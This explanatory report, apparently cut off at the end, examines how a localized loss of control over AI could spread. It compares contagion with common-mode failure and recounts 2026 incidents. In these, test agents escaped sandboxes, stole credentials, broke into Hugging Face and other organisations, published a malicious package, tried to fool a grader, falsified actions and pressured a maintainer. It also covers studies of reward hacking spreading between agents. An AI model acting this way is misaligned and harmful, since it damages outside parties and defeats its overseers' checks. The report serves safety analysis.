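# How a localized loss of control over AI could spread beyond its origin

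## What is a localized loss of control, and in what ways could it spread?

Companies now let artificial intelligence (AI) systems write software, answer customers and move money with little supervision. Occasionally a system does something that nobody responsible for it wanted, and usually somebody notices and switches it off. Researchers and lawmakers use the term "loss of control" for cases where switching it off is hard or no longer possible. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, found that the literature deals almost entirely with preventing such cases and hardly at all with how to respond once one has begun. By then, the problem may already be spreading from the company, industry or country where it started, through any of its connections to cloud providers, customers, suppliers and banks.

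### How much control has to go

Definitions of loss of control differ mainly over how hard it must be to regain control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by a large international group of experts, uses the term only for general-purpose AI systems that operate outside anyone's control when regaining it is "either extremely costly or impossible". According to the report, existing systems in February 2026 showed early signs of the necessary abilities, but not at the level required. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses similar wording ("no clear path to regaining control") and covers one system or many, whether control is lost by accident or by intent. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) uses a much broader definition, under which an agent is out of control when it takes an action that its operator did not authorise, the action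 changes something in the outside world, and no safeguard interrupts the change. Cases that meet this definition are already common.

In the *Loss of Control Playbook* from the research organisation Apollo Research, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) tried to sort out the disagreement by looking at the specific scenarios that writers describe. They went through 130 works, found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four leading definitions, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough to estimate their economic cost. They then placed the 12 on axes of severity (how many people suffer and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm).

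Stix and colleagues distinguish three degrees of loss of control. *Deviation* covers events that do some harm but are fairly easy to contain, such as when a coding assistant deleted a company's live database after its user had told it to change nothing. *Bounded loss of control* causes great damage that people can still contain, though with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. *Strict loss of control* is maximal and permanent, with human extinction as the main example. The line between Deviation and Bounded loss of control is about $1.4 billion in damage. Stix and colleagues took this threshold from a 2011 risk assessment by the US Department of Homeland Security, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event once it cost $1 billion, and adjusted it for inflation.

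The paper does not count Deviation as loss of control, because none of its 12 scenarios fell below the threshold (the least costly came to about $30 billion) and a looser definition would include things that happen today. The argument from the scenarios is weaker than it looks, because they were drawn from writing about the future of advanced AI, where there is little reason to discuss small mishaps. For lack of better data, the paper also uses the same cost estimate for both axes of its chart, severity and persistence, so the chart has no separate place for an event that is small but very hard to stop.

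Spread would start from a *localized loss of control*, in which AI systems act against the intentions of those responsible, who cannot promptly stop them, while the trouble is still confined to one firm, sector or country. This definition depends more on time and place than on financial losses. The deleted database does not qualify, because control was easy to regain. A trading agent that kept placing orders for two days after its bank had tried to shut it off would qualify, even if it lost far less than $1.4 billion. Stix and colleagues write that a scenario can cascade from one degree into the next, and that events in a single nation could set off a Strict loss of control that affects all nations.

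Whether a loss of control is called localized also depends on what people can see. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* grades the warning signs from 0 to 5. Isolated incidents in real use are level 2, a consistent pattern across different deployments is level 3, widespread incidents are level 4, and a breakdown of the control mechanisms is level 5. A case that looks like level 2 may have reached a higher level without anyone noticing.

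### Models, weights and agents

Most AI products use a *foundation model*, a large general-purpose model that one developer trains and many other companies build on. Training produces a very long list of numbers, the model's *weights*, which contain everything the model has learned. Anyone who has the file of weights can copy it.

What happens after a loss of control depends heavily on who holds the model's files. A *hosted model* runs on its provider's servers. Customers use it over the internet, and the provider can change or withdraw it for all of them at once. An *open-weight model* is one whose files anyone can download and run. Its developer can publish a better version but cannot recall the copies people already have.

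An *AI agent* is a model with the means to act. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a report on insuring AI, describes agents as systems that receive high-level instructions in ordinary language, form plans and take consequential actions, such as placing orders, moving funds or modifying software, with limited or no human oversight. An agent includes more than its weights. Stix and colleagues also count the databases an AI system consults and certain prompts that steer it as part of the system.

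### Four things that can travel

The most literal way a loss of control could spread is for the AI system to start running on other machines. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as an agent copying its weights, application code and runtime environment to other computers without human supervision. An agent built on an open-weight model can download the weights, whereas one built on a hosted model would have to steal them. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute measured a rise in this ability from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, but saw no system try to self-replicate spontaneously. An agent can also get into other organisations' systems without copying itself, as OpenAI's agents did in the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a model-hosting company.

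A *disposition* is a lasting tendency of a model to behave in a certain way, such as cheating on tasks. Because it is stored in the weights, it can pass to models that inherit those weights or are trained to imitate the original model, even months later and at companies that never heard of the original incident. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes a shorter-lived kind of spread, in which one agent's unsafe plan reaches another through a message or a shared file, and the second agent continues it as work in progress. The second agent's weights don't change, so resetting the session removes the plan, whereas a disposition would remain after a reset.

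Damage can spread to people and organizations that don't use AI. If a customer's agent empties the customer's account, a supplier who has never used an agent still goes unpaid. When both sides use agents, the damage may look like ordinary business. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes errors that one agent passes on and the next accepts as valid input, often with broader consequences at each step. Enough damage can itself amount to a loss of control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people can lose control through disruption alone, without any AI gaining it.

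Efforts to stop the system also do harm. Stix and colleagues mention shutting down or replacing critical servers. Gruetzemacher sets out three increasingly drastic classes of response: kill switches and closer monitoring, shutting down networks, and cutting off power and production to prevent an even worse outcome. He expects that losing digital infrastructure could cause a supply-chain catastrophe, and that losing power would endanger people who depend on life-support equipment. The people harmed may have had no contact with the AI system. Fear of hurting them also slows the response, and Gruetzemacher argues that officials will order a shutdown more readily if they know beforehand that society can cope with it.

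### Contagion and common-mode failure

A cold spreads through an office by *contagion*, with each sick person infecting others. *Common source outbreaks*, a public-health lesson from OppiaMobile, describes a wedding where the food stood in the sun all day and many guests fell ill that evening. The guests had not infected one another but had all eaten from the same dish. Engineers call it a *common-mode failure* when many parties fail together because they depend on the same faulty part. Sending a sick colleague home helps contain the cold, but keeping the wedding guests apart would not help because the illness comes from the food, which has to be removed.

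Some outbreaks begin in one way and continue in the other, and OppiaMobile calls these mixed epidemics. A well-known example from computer security is NotPetya, a 2017 cyberattack that people carried out, with no AI out of control. *Bending the Curve* (Flowerday, Lipskiy and colleagues, 2026) describes how it entered many companies at once through a corrupted software update, then moved from machine to machine inside each company by misusing credentials and remote-administration tools.

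An unsafe plan that AI agents pass to one another spreads by contagion, while a fault in a hosted model that thousands of services use is a common-mode failure. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), by two economists in the US Federal Reserve system, shows why spreading risk across many agents does not remove common-mode failure. In its model, each agent has its own mishaps, with an average loss of μ, and a shared shock of size M hits all agents with probability p. As the number of agents grows, the separate mishaps average out to μ, but the shared shock does not shrink. Suppose p is 1% and a supervisor looks at the average over the worst 5% of outcomes. The shock adds M × 0.01 / 0.05, or 0.2M, to that average, which is twenty times the 0.01M it adds to the average over all outcomes.

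Nagaraj and Lee prove that giving every agent a different model does not necessarily solve this. If agents rely more heavily on one another's behaviour when conditions worsen, their losses rise and fall together even though the agents share no component. A regulator who saw many firms fail in the same week therefore could not tell from that alone whether the cause was a shared component or the agents' growing reliance on one another.

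### The arithmetic of contagion

Epidemiologists describe contagion by the number of new cases that each case causes. Delamater, Street and colleagues (2019), in *Complexity of the Basic Reproduction Number (R0)*, list its three main ingredients: how often people meet, how likely infection is at each contact, and how long a person stays contagious. The simplest version, as in *Simulation applications to support teaching and research in epidemiological dynamics*, just multiplies them. For a fault that travels along a link between organisations, the last ingredient becomes the time until somebody cuts the link:

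**new cases per case = contacts per day × chance of passing the problem on × days until someone cuts the link**

Suppose an affected company has 10 contacts a day and a 5% chance of passing the problem on at each. If it is cut off after four days, it passes the problem to an average of 10 × 0.05 × 4 = 2 others. At that rate, two cases lead to four, and the tenth round alone adds 1,024. If it is cut off after one day, the average is 10 × 0.05 × 1 = 0.5, and the chain dies out after an average of two cases, counting the first. An outbreak tends to grow when the average number passed on is above 1 and to end when it is below 1. With these figures, the average is exactly 1 if the company is cut off after two days.

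The two calculations differ only in time, and halving the time reduces spread as much as halving the chance of transmission. Much of that time may be *detection lag*, the interval between the start of a problem and its discovery by someone able to act. An off switch that works in a minute is of little use to people who learn of the problem on the fourth day. In the SolarWinds attack, another case of human intruders, Flowerday and colleagues note that corrupted updates went out months before anyone discovered them. At 10 contacts a day, a problem that goes undetected for 90 days makes 900 contacts, and the chance of transmission at each would have to stay below about one in 900 for the problem to die out without intervention.

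The calculation is rough even where it applies. Wu and colleagues, who use the same reasoning for AI agents, warn that repeated contacts shift the threshold. If the 10 daily contacts are always the same 10 partners, 90 days at 5% gives a calculated 45 new cases, but there can be at most 10. The reproduction number also depends on more than the thing that spreads. Delamater and colleagues cite a review that found feasible values for measles from 3.7 to 203.3, depending on where and how people lived. The number also doesn't measure speed. With ten contacts a minute, a 5% chance of transmission per contact and a cutoff after four minutes, it is still 2, but the tenth round arrives within forty minutes. Nobody can yet measure it for a population of AI agents because, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge, that would take experiments on whole clusters of them.

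The formula does not work for common-mode failure. Customers of a faulty hosted model do not pass the fault on, so the number of new cases per case is zero, yet every customer may be in trouble within the hour. The important factors are how many users depend on the source and how soon its owner can repair it.

The comparison with a virus also fails because an AI system with a goal could choose its targets. It could go after systems that connect to many others, such as the login services and software-deployment tools that Flowerday and colleagues identify as hubs. Nagaraj and Lee quantify a related weakness in splitting a network into compartments. In a large, randomly connected network where each case causes two more, an outbreak that takes off reaches about 80% of the agents. Splitting the network into ten sealed compartments limits the outbreak to about 8% if it starts in one compartment,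 but an attacker who starts outbreaks in all ten can still reach about 80%.

Gruetzemacher expects that a system working against its operators might also leave dormant copies on scattered devices that reactivate when people relax the restrictions, so disconnecting it would stop it only temporarily. For accidents, he recommends automatic circuit breakers, like those that halt trading on a stock exchange, because the problem ends once the connection is cut. Against an adversarial system, he recommends measures that escalate in planned steps and stay in force until someone has verified that the threat is gone.

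### The channels

A *channel* is any link through which the AI system, its faults or the damage it causes can reach others. The main candidates are:

- AI agents that work together and read one another's messages and files
- a foundation model on which many services run
- models that someone has made by training an existing model further
- training data that one model generates and another learns from
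- cloud providers, which rent computers to customers of every kind
- software that organisations share, along with its updates
- financial ties, such as loans, insurance and common investments
- connections across national borders, over which any of the others may run

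## Has an AI problem already crossed from one organisation to others?

AI problems crossed from one organisation to others several times in 2026. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on its own computers broke into the servers of Hugging Face and used other people's accounts at four more online services. Also in July, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, found that its agents had entered the systems of three organisations, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) caught agents trying to get malicious code into a real software project. All these agents were taking tests of hacking ability with some of the usual safeguards switched off. The organisations they reached had no part in the tests.

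### From a missing file to Hugging Face's servers

OpenAI trains and tests many of its models in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that limit what a model's actions can affect. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the sandboxes in the July tests had no direct internet access. Agents could still install software through Artifactory, an internal OpenAI service that fetched packages from the internet for them. Many agents used the same copy of the service with the same login. Artifactory therefore connected the agents to one another and, indirectly, to the outside world.

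On 12 May, during a training run, an agent that lacked a file of protein data left a note in Artifactory asking other agents to upload it. Others found such notes and added their own. On 26 May, agents got onto the internet through Artifactory, partly by using what they had read there. Around the same time, a team inside OpenAI noticed an agent using the Artifactory message board and some of the forbidden internet access. On 26 June, agents gained administrator rights over Artifactory, and the next day a security tool raised an alarm. Staff on call traced it to ExploitGym, a test in which agents attack software through a specified flaw. They saw that the agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages, and advised that the test could continue.

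The agents' traffic brought Artifactory down on 4 July. On 5 July responders found an unauthorised user account, took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt version came online early on 6 July, and the tests resumed on 7 July. Just after midnight on 8 July, agents were on the internet again, and by that afternoon they had a new message board.

From there they moved outwards quickly. On 9 July an agent looking for test answers took control of an application that a customer of Modal, a cloud firm, was using to host a similar test. Modal's own platform was not compromised, but the application gave the agents a base outside OpenAI. On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them for the other agents. Between 11 and 13 July agents ran commands on 41 of the servers Hugging Face uses to process datasets, and gained administrator-level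 access to a cluster of its machines. They also collected credentials for its cloud accounts and internal messaging, and downloaded four private code repositories.

Hugging Face's monitoring, which uses a language model to sort through security signals, detected the intrusion, and the company cut the agents off on 13 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an autonomous AI attacker of unknown origin. The company's staff had first tried to analyse the attack logs with leading hosted models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands, so the staff switched to an open-weight model on their own machines.

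On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer worried about its own data. Two days later an alarm about unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems led to an investigation. On 20 July the investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside platform, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) publicly named its own models as the source.

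### Eight days or sixty-eight

OpenAI's detection lag depends on which event counts as the start of the problem.

| Starting point | Date (2026) | Days until OpenAI's alert on 19 July |
|---|---|---|
| First message between agents | 12 May | 68 |
| First unintended internet access through Artifactory | 26 May | 54 |
| Internet access regained after the clean-up | 8 July | 11 |
| Intrusion into the Modal customer's application | 9 July | 10 |
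| Intrusion into Hugging Face's servers | 11 July | 8 |

Even the shortest of these lags was too long to help Hugging Face, which had thrown the agents out six days before OpenAI's alert. Luck may also have helped stop the attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that a large share of the agents stopped simultaneously at around 01:30 on 12 July. All the main coordinators of the attack were gone by early that day. The three investigators, two from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had written. They suspect that some outside process killed the agents, but they do not know what it was.

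The end of the lag is also debatable. Staff at OpenAI had seen parts of the problem in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July. If the alarm of 27 June counts as discovery, the lag from the first message was 46 days, and OpenAI took another 22 days to recognise what it had found. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant the messages between agents were. Faster alarms would have shortened only part of this delay.

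Stopping the agents also took time. OpenAI says the alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July and that it began shutting down test runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's cloud systems, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. OpenAI reported that it had shut down the workloads of the model family behind the attack by 23 July, but it then found one more version still running and stopped it on 29 July.

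OpenAI has since extended its monitoring of models' written reasoning to tests like these. It estimates that this monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's servers. That might still have been too late for the Modal customer, whose application the agents entered almost two days before they reached Hugging Face.

### Why the first clean-up did not end the problem

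The responders on 5 July treated the incident as a break-in to one piece of software. They removed the shared login, closed the known route to administrator rights and reported the flaw to JFrog, the company that makes Artifactory. Rebuilding the service also wiped the agents' messages. But the rebuilt service still connected the sandboxes to the internet, and it had other flaws that nobody at OpenAI knew about.

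The clean-up also left the model unchanged. An internal research model that was never meant for release drove most of the attack. OpenAI had trained it during the weeks when agents could exchange messages and reach the internet through Artifactory. When OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the model, it found that agents had increasingly probed their surroundings and shared data with one another without permission, and that the training had rewarded some of this behaviour. Deleting the messages removed the agents' shared plans, but any tendency to look for such channels remained in the model's weights. OpenAI is cautious about how much this contributed to the attack, because its evidence is a trend over training, not an experiment.

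The agents also had the same reason to cheat as before. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and some of these may be impossible. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. When the tests resumed on 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on them.

On 19 July, agents running on an internal model that had not made the original break-in found keys in Artifactory and used them to regain administrator access. Earlier agents had left the keys there in sessions that had ended days before. OpenAI eventually removed Artifactory from its research sandboxes.

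### The links and who could cut them

The agents reached outsiders through shared internal software, exposed credentials and third-party platforms, and no single company could close all these routes. OpenAI controlled Artifactory. Hugging Face could revoke the credentials for its own service, but it had to contact Modal to get the agents locked out of the customer's application. The agents also stored stolen credentials and files in a user's account on another platform, which OpenAI's report does not name. They had got into that account with a password or key that was already public.

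The attack was only partly contagion, because the models never left OpenAI's computers. Hugging Face's servers carried out the agents' commands, but no model was running there, so stopping the test runs at OpenAI stopped the agents everywhere. Stopping the runs could not undo the copying of data or make the stolen credentials safe to use again.

However, the agents did use some victims to reach others. They used the Modal customer's application in the attack on Hugging Face, and used signing material taken from Hugging Face to download a private file from a user's account there. They also collected dozens of keys to other companies' services, which could have enabled further attacks.

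The most dangerous route would have been through the models and software that Hugging Face distributes to the public. Hugging Face checked these and found no sign of tampering. Agents did alter one private code repository and propose a change to the company's source code, but nobody merged it.

### What the agents were after

The METR and Redwood investigators found that the agents went into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's grader worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI had at first described the attack as an attempt to steal test answers from Hugging Face's database. Within hours of setting up their main message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task, but they concluded from the published paper on ExploitGym that the grader would also check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the attack gained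 them nothing, and they could have handed in their answers on the first day.

About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. When the attack accelerated on 11 July, more than 90% of the 533 agents then established on the message board quickly took part, although many had written in their reasoning that it was outside their task. OpenAI describes one agent that paused because it had no permission to attack, then carried on after another agent posted "GO" on the board. Some agents refused to take part and left.

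OpenAI's explanation is that the agents cheated to earn higher scores, kept working on tasks that looked impossible, communicated without permission and adopted goals from one another. METR's findings are consistent with all of this, but its investigation was not fully independent. OpenAI chose the period under review, 26 June to 13 July, and could redact non-public information. Apart from one transcript, the investigators saw almost nothing from before 7 July. OpenAI is therefore the only source for the account of the first notes in May and for that of the attacks on its own systems after 13 July.

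The investigators also had too much material to read themselves. They gave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, and say they cannot rule out that it misled them. About 7% of the transcripts contained actions that agents had falsified. These were small trials, and in the reasoning METR examined, the agents aimed to deceive the automated grader, not people. If agents had used the same methods against human monitors, the lag could have been longer.

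### Anthropic's three organisations

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude models had broken into real systems, belonging to three organisations. The models could reach these systems without escaping their test environment. Their instructions said they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that built the tests, had left the connection open.

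In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company because its fictional target had the same name as the company's website. It extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. The model eventually recognised that the company was real in all four runs, but it never stopped for that reason. In another case, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped once it concluded that the target was real.

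The remaining case came closest to uncontrolled spread. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry from which Python programmers install software. PyPI's security systems removed it after about an hour, but 15 real systems had already downloaded and run it. One was a security company's scanner, and the model used the scanner's credentials to get further into the company's systems. The model had not targeted the company or known that it existed.

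Anthropic says the earliest incidents happened in April and that it discovered them on 24 July, at least 85 days later. That lag is longer than any in the OpenAI case, and it might have been longer still if another company had not published its own failure. The same faulty arrangement affected three different models, which makes this a common-mode failure. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that a wider search of 481 million transcripts raised the count of incidents to four, all in tests built by the same partner.

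Anthropic first described the incidents as more an operational failure than a failure of alignment, meaning the models' tendency to act as people intend. It now calls the behaviour misaligned. When Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation, Mythos 5 still took offensive actions while acknowledging a greater chance of real harm. The company adds that the models worked alone, kept to the exercise they had been given and did not hide what they had done. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new filter that blocks attempts to escape a test, ends the task and alerts a person.

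### The UK institute's tests

AISI tests models for governments and the public, and in this case it had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the developers' filters against misuse of hacking skills. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 122 runs of one hacking challenge with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, spread over nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. These numbers are small, and most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent.

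That agent submitted malicious code to a public open-source project, then invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no real-world harm as a result, but it writes that in several cases the outcome depended on human vigilance and the margin was narrow. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* quotes AISI's description of the episode as its clearest example of sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour towards a real person without specific instructions.

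An agent also left public messages on GitHub, the site that hosts the project, with instructions for reusing the accounts and files it had created. Later agents working on the same challenge found and used them. As at OpenAI, a shared service had connected separate runs, but this one was on the public internet, and GitHub had to help remove what the agents had left.

The unauthorised activity ran from 25 to 28 July, so AISI took at most about three days to detect it. General security monitoring raised an alert when data left a test machine by an unusual route, and staff ended all the runs within an hour.

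### How far the test conditions explain the cases

None of these agents was working for an ordinary customer. Their developers or testers had removed protections to measure what the models could do, and had asked them to attack something. OpenAI later found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym can fall more than a hundredfold when it restores the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT. OpenAI designed and ran that comparison itself. If the result is right, the same models would have been much less likely to attack Hugging Face from inside a commercial product.

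The trouble at OpenAI did not start in a hacking test. The agent that tried to break out through Artifactory on 8 May was filling in a spreadsheet, and the one that wrote the first note on 12 May was looking for a protein file. Impossible tasks also explain only part of the problem, since AISI found that in some runs agents went beyond their remit even though they had what they needed to solve the challenge as intended. Developers will keep testing their strongest models with reduced safeguards to find out what the models can do. During those tests, protection has to come from the sandbox, which failed at OpenAI and was open by mistake in Anthropic's tests.

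It is less clear whether the OpenAI case was a localized loss of control. Before 8 July the agents were acting against OpenAI's intentions and most of the trouble was inside the company, although agents had already used exposed Hugging Face credentials in May. OpenAI could have ended the test runs on any day, and it did so within hours of understanding the problem. The case falls well short of the definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, under which regaining control must be extremely costly or impossible. OpenAI's ability to stop the agents mattered less to Hugging Face, which could not shut them down itself and did not know whose they were.

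The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has collected 44 cases in which agents built by leading AI companies escaped a sandbox, made up results or did something their users had not wanted. The number that reached outsiders is harder to know because the victims may not notice. Anthropic initially managed to contact two of the three organisations that its models had entered, and neither had detected the intrusion.

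## Can misbehaviour pass between AI agents that work together?

In experiments, misbehaviour passes easily between at least some models. Agents that rarely cheat when they work alone often cheat after seeing another agent get away with it. This takes no retraining, because a model's behaviour depends on its *context* as well as its weights. The context is the text the model has read since the session began, including its instructions, the files it has opened and the messages it has received. An agent that can write into another agent's context can change what that agent does next.

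Agents in a team constantly send one another messages and plans, edit code in a shared folder and leave notes in memory files that later sessions read. Some links between agents exist by accident, as OpenAI's message board did. Wu and colleagues examined 14 public set-ups for testing agents and found that in one, an agent's supposedly separate container could read data directly from another's.

The same influence can spread between companies when their agents deal with each other. Anita Srinivasan (2026), writing about liability law, describes systems in which a main agent splits up a request and hands the parts to specialised agents, often from different companies. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* distinguishes agents under one organisation, agents from several organisations that have agreed on common rules, and agents that meet on the open internet. A single organisation can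 stop or reset every agent involved only in the first case.

### One accepted cheat

The most detailed measurements concern *reward hacking*, which means earning a passing score by exploiting flaws in the grading. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six commercial models and about 20,000 agents. Vaid preregistered each experiment, recording its design and predictions before running it.

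Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. Agents had instructions not to use tricks to pass the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not finish the task properly. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass, for example with code that recognised the test's input and returned the wrong answer.

Seven percent of the agents working alone cheated. Agents in teams could look up the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round and whether the automatic check had accepted it. The cheating rate was 94% among those that saw an accepted cheat and 4% among those that saw only honest work.

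The jump from 7% to 94% overstates the example's effect, because the team instructions also included a sentence explaining that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. That sentence by itself led 30 of 68 lone agents to cheat. A fairer comparison varies only the number of accepted cheats in the record.

| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
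| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Luna supplied about 80% of all the agents, and five of the six commercial models came from OpenAI. The sixth, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

Vaid offers two explanations for the copying. The label may act as permission, and the colleague's code also supplies a method that works where every honest solution fails. Both seem to matter, because copying fell from 96% to 68% but remained common when Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Even so, 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record cheated too, so catching a cheat does not stop others from learning it if they can still see the record.

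Warnings worked better, provided they came early. When the record had no labels, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. One warning from an honest agent in the team chat cut that number to 12, and two warnings cut it to 2. Once the system had labelled the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

### Through a network of 256 agents

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. In each, one planted agent cheated in every round, 64 planted agents always submitted honest code, and the other 191 could cheat or not. Each agent saw the previous round's code from six neighbours, with no labels. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. On the first of two problems, where honest agents posted no warnings, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds.

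With six readers and a 44% chance, the contagion formula gives 6 × 0.44, or about 2.6 new cases per case in a single round. Leaving out the quarter of agents that Vaid had planted to stay honest lowers this to about 2. Both figures are well above the threshold of 1, but cheating rose only about 1.4-fold per round, even counting agents who continued cheating from the previous round. The formula overestimates growth because neighbours share readers, some of those readers are already cheating, and the 44% includes agents with several cheating neighbours, so it is too high for a single contact.

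Contagion also explains only part of the cheating. About 21 of the 191 agents (11%) cheated in the first round, but only the planted cheater's six neighbours could have seen its code, so at least 15 agents must have found the trick without it. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest colleagues fail, and none did with an empty record, which suggests that seeing others fail led agents to cheat. The faulty test pushed many agents towards cheating at once (a common-mode failure), and copying then added to their number. Repairing the test would have ended the problem, which removing the first cheater would not have done.

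On the second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so a reproduction number from one task is a poor guide to another. When honest agents posted warnings on the first problem, the cheating rate after three rounds was 12%, compared with 30% without the warnings.

The shape of the network may also matter, but the evidence conflicts. Vaid found slightly more cheating in randomly linked networks (34%) than in clustered ones, where an agent's neighbours are also linked to each other (26%), but the comparison was too small to be conclusive. *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that beliefs spread further in clustered networks. Agents in these networks can hear the same claim from several neighbours, which may matter more for spreading a belief than for spreading working code.

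### From one developer's model to another's

Companies that deal with one another may use different models, so cheating might have to pass from one model to another to spread between them. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, trained small open-weight models until they cheated, then gave their code to other models as examples. After ten examples from one small Qwen model, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 85% of its submissions, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 77% and GPT-5.5 in 0.4%. This is almost the reverse of Vaid's result, in which the OpenAI models were affected and a newer Claude model was not.

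GPT-5.5's resistance also had limits. When Hu and colleagues showed it the test failures and let it try again, it cheated in about 25% of the tasks it had first failed. Cheating could spread through plans as well as code, since models that wrote honest programs on their own sometimes implemented a cheating planner's advice.

Hu and colleagues derive a reproduction number for this setting:

**R = k × θ / u**

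Here k is the number of earlier submissions each agent reads, θ is the chance that it cheats after reading exactly one that cheats, and u is the chance that it solves the task when none of them cheats. Suppose each agent reads five submissions and θ is 10%. If agents can solve 80% of the tasks, R is 5 × 0.10 / 0.80, or about 0.6, and the cheat dies out because honest solutions replace it among the examples agents read. If they can solve only 25%, R is 2 and the cheat spreads. On hard tasks, the cheat persisted in several chains of agents after the original cheater had left. In one chain of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents, it became more common as the code gathered more persuasive comments justifying it.

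Wu and colleagues tested more serious misbehaviour than cheating on a coding test, such as breaches of medical privacy and improper refunds, in 20 simulated scenarios. Four models did harm in 0–5% of runs on normal tasks, but in 40–95% of runs when they inherited a half-finished harmful job with the instruction "Continue". Each scenario ran only once per model and condition, and a modified model wrote the harmful part. The test covered a single handover, so it did not show whether the second agent would pass the job on to a third.

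### Why teams check less

A team of AI agents can also behave worse than a single agent without any agent copying another. *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that, in 12 tasks, teams met business goals better than single agents but were less aligned. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) investigated why.

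In one task, a single agent or a team (a manager and eight programmers) had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and only 1 for the less capable Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, building a news recommender that had to keep out misinformation, Mythos Preview's gap was only 3 points, so a safe result on one task is a poor guide to results on others.

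The main cause in the sepsis task was *diffusion of responsibility*. Each programmer looked after its own part, and teams were less likely than single agents to run the whole program on real data, to notice that it missed sick patients and, if they noticed, to fix it. Across all the models, single agents caught 24 percentage points more of the cases than teams did. The gap shrank to 4 points when Srinivasan and colleagues controlled for whether anyone had tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it. Diffusion of responsibility explained the news recommender results less well.

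Mutual review, a group chat and telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for safety did not reliably close the gap. The best remedy was to name one agent as safety lead, with authority to change any file, and to have the manager write a safety specification before dividing up the work. These results come only from Claude models, and another Claude model judged from the transcripts what each agent had tested or ignored.

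A team whose members each assume that someone else is checking will take longer to notice a fault, whether it arose inside the team or came from outside, and this delays containment. Appointing a safety lead is also difficult when the agents belong to different owners. *Worse Together* (2026), a study of agents that each serve a different user, found that they often did worse than one shared coordinator, partly because they left work unfinished.

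### Does the influence end with the session?

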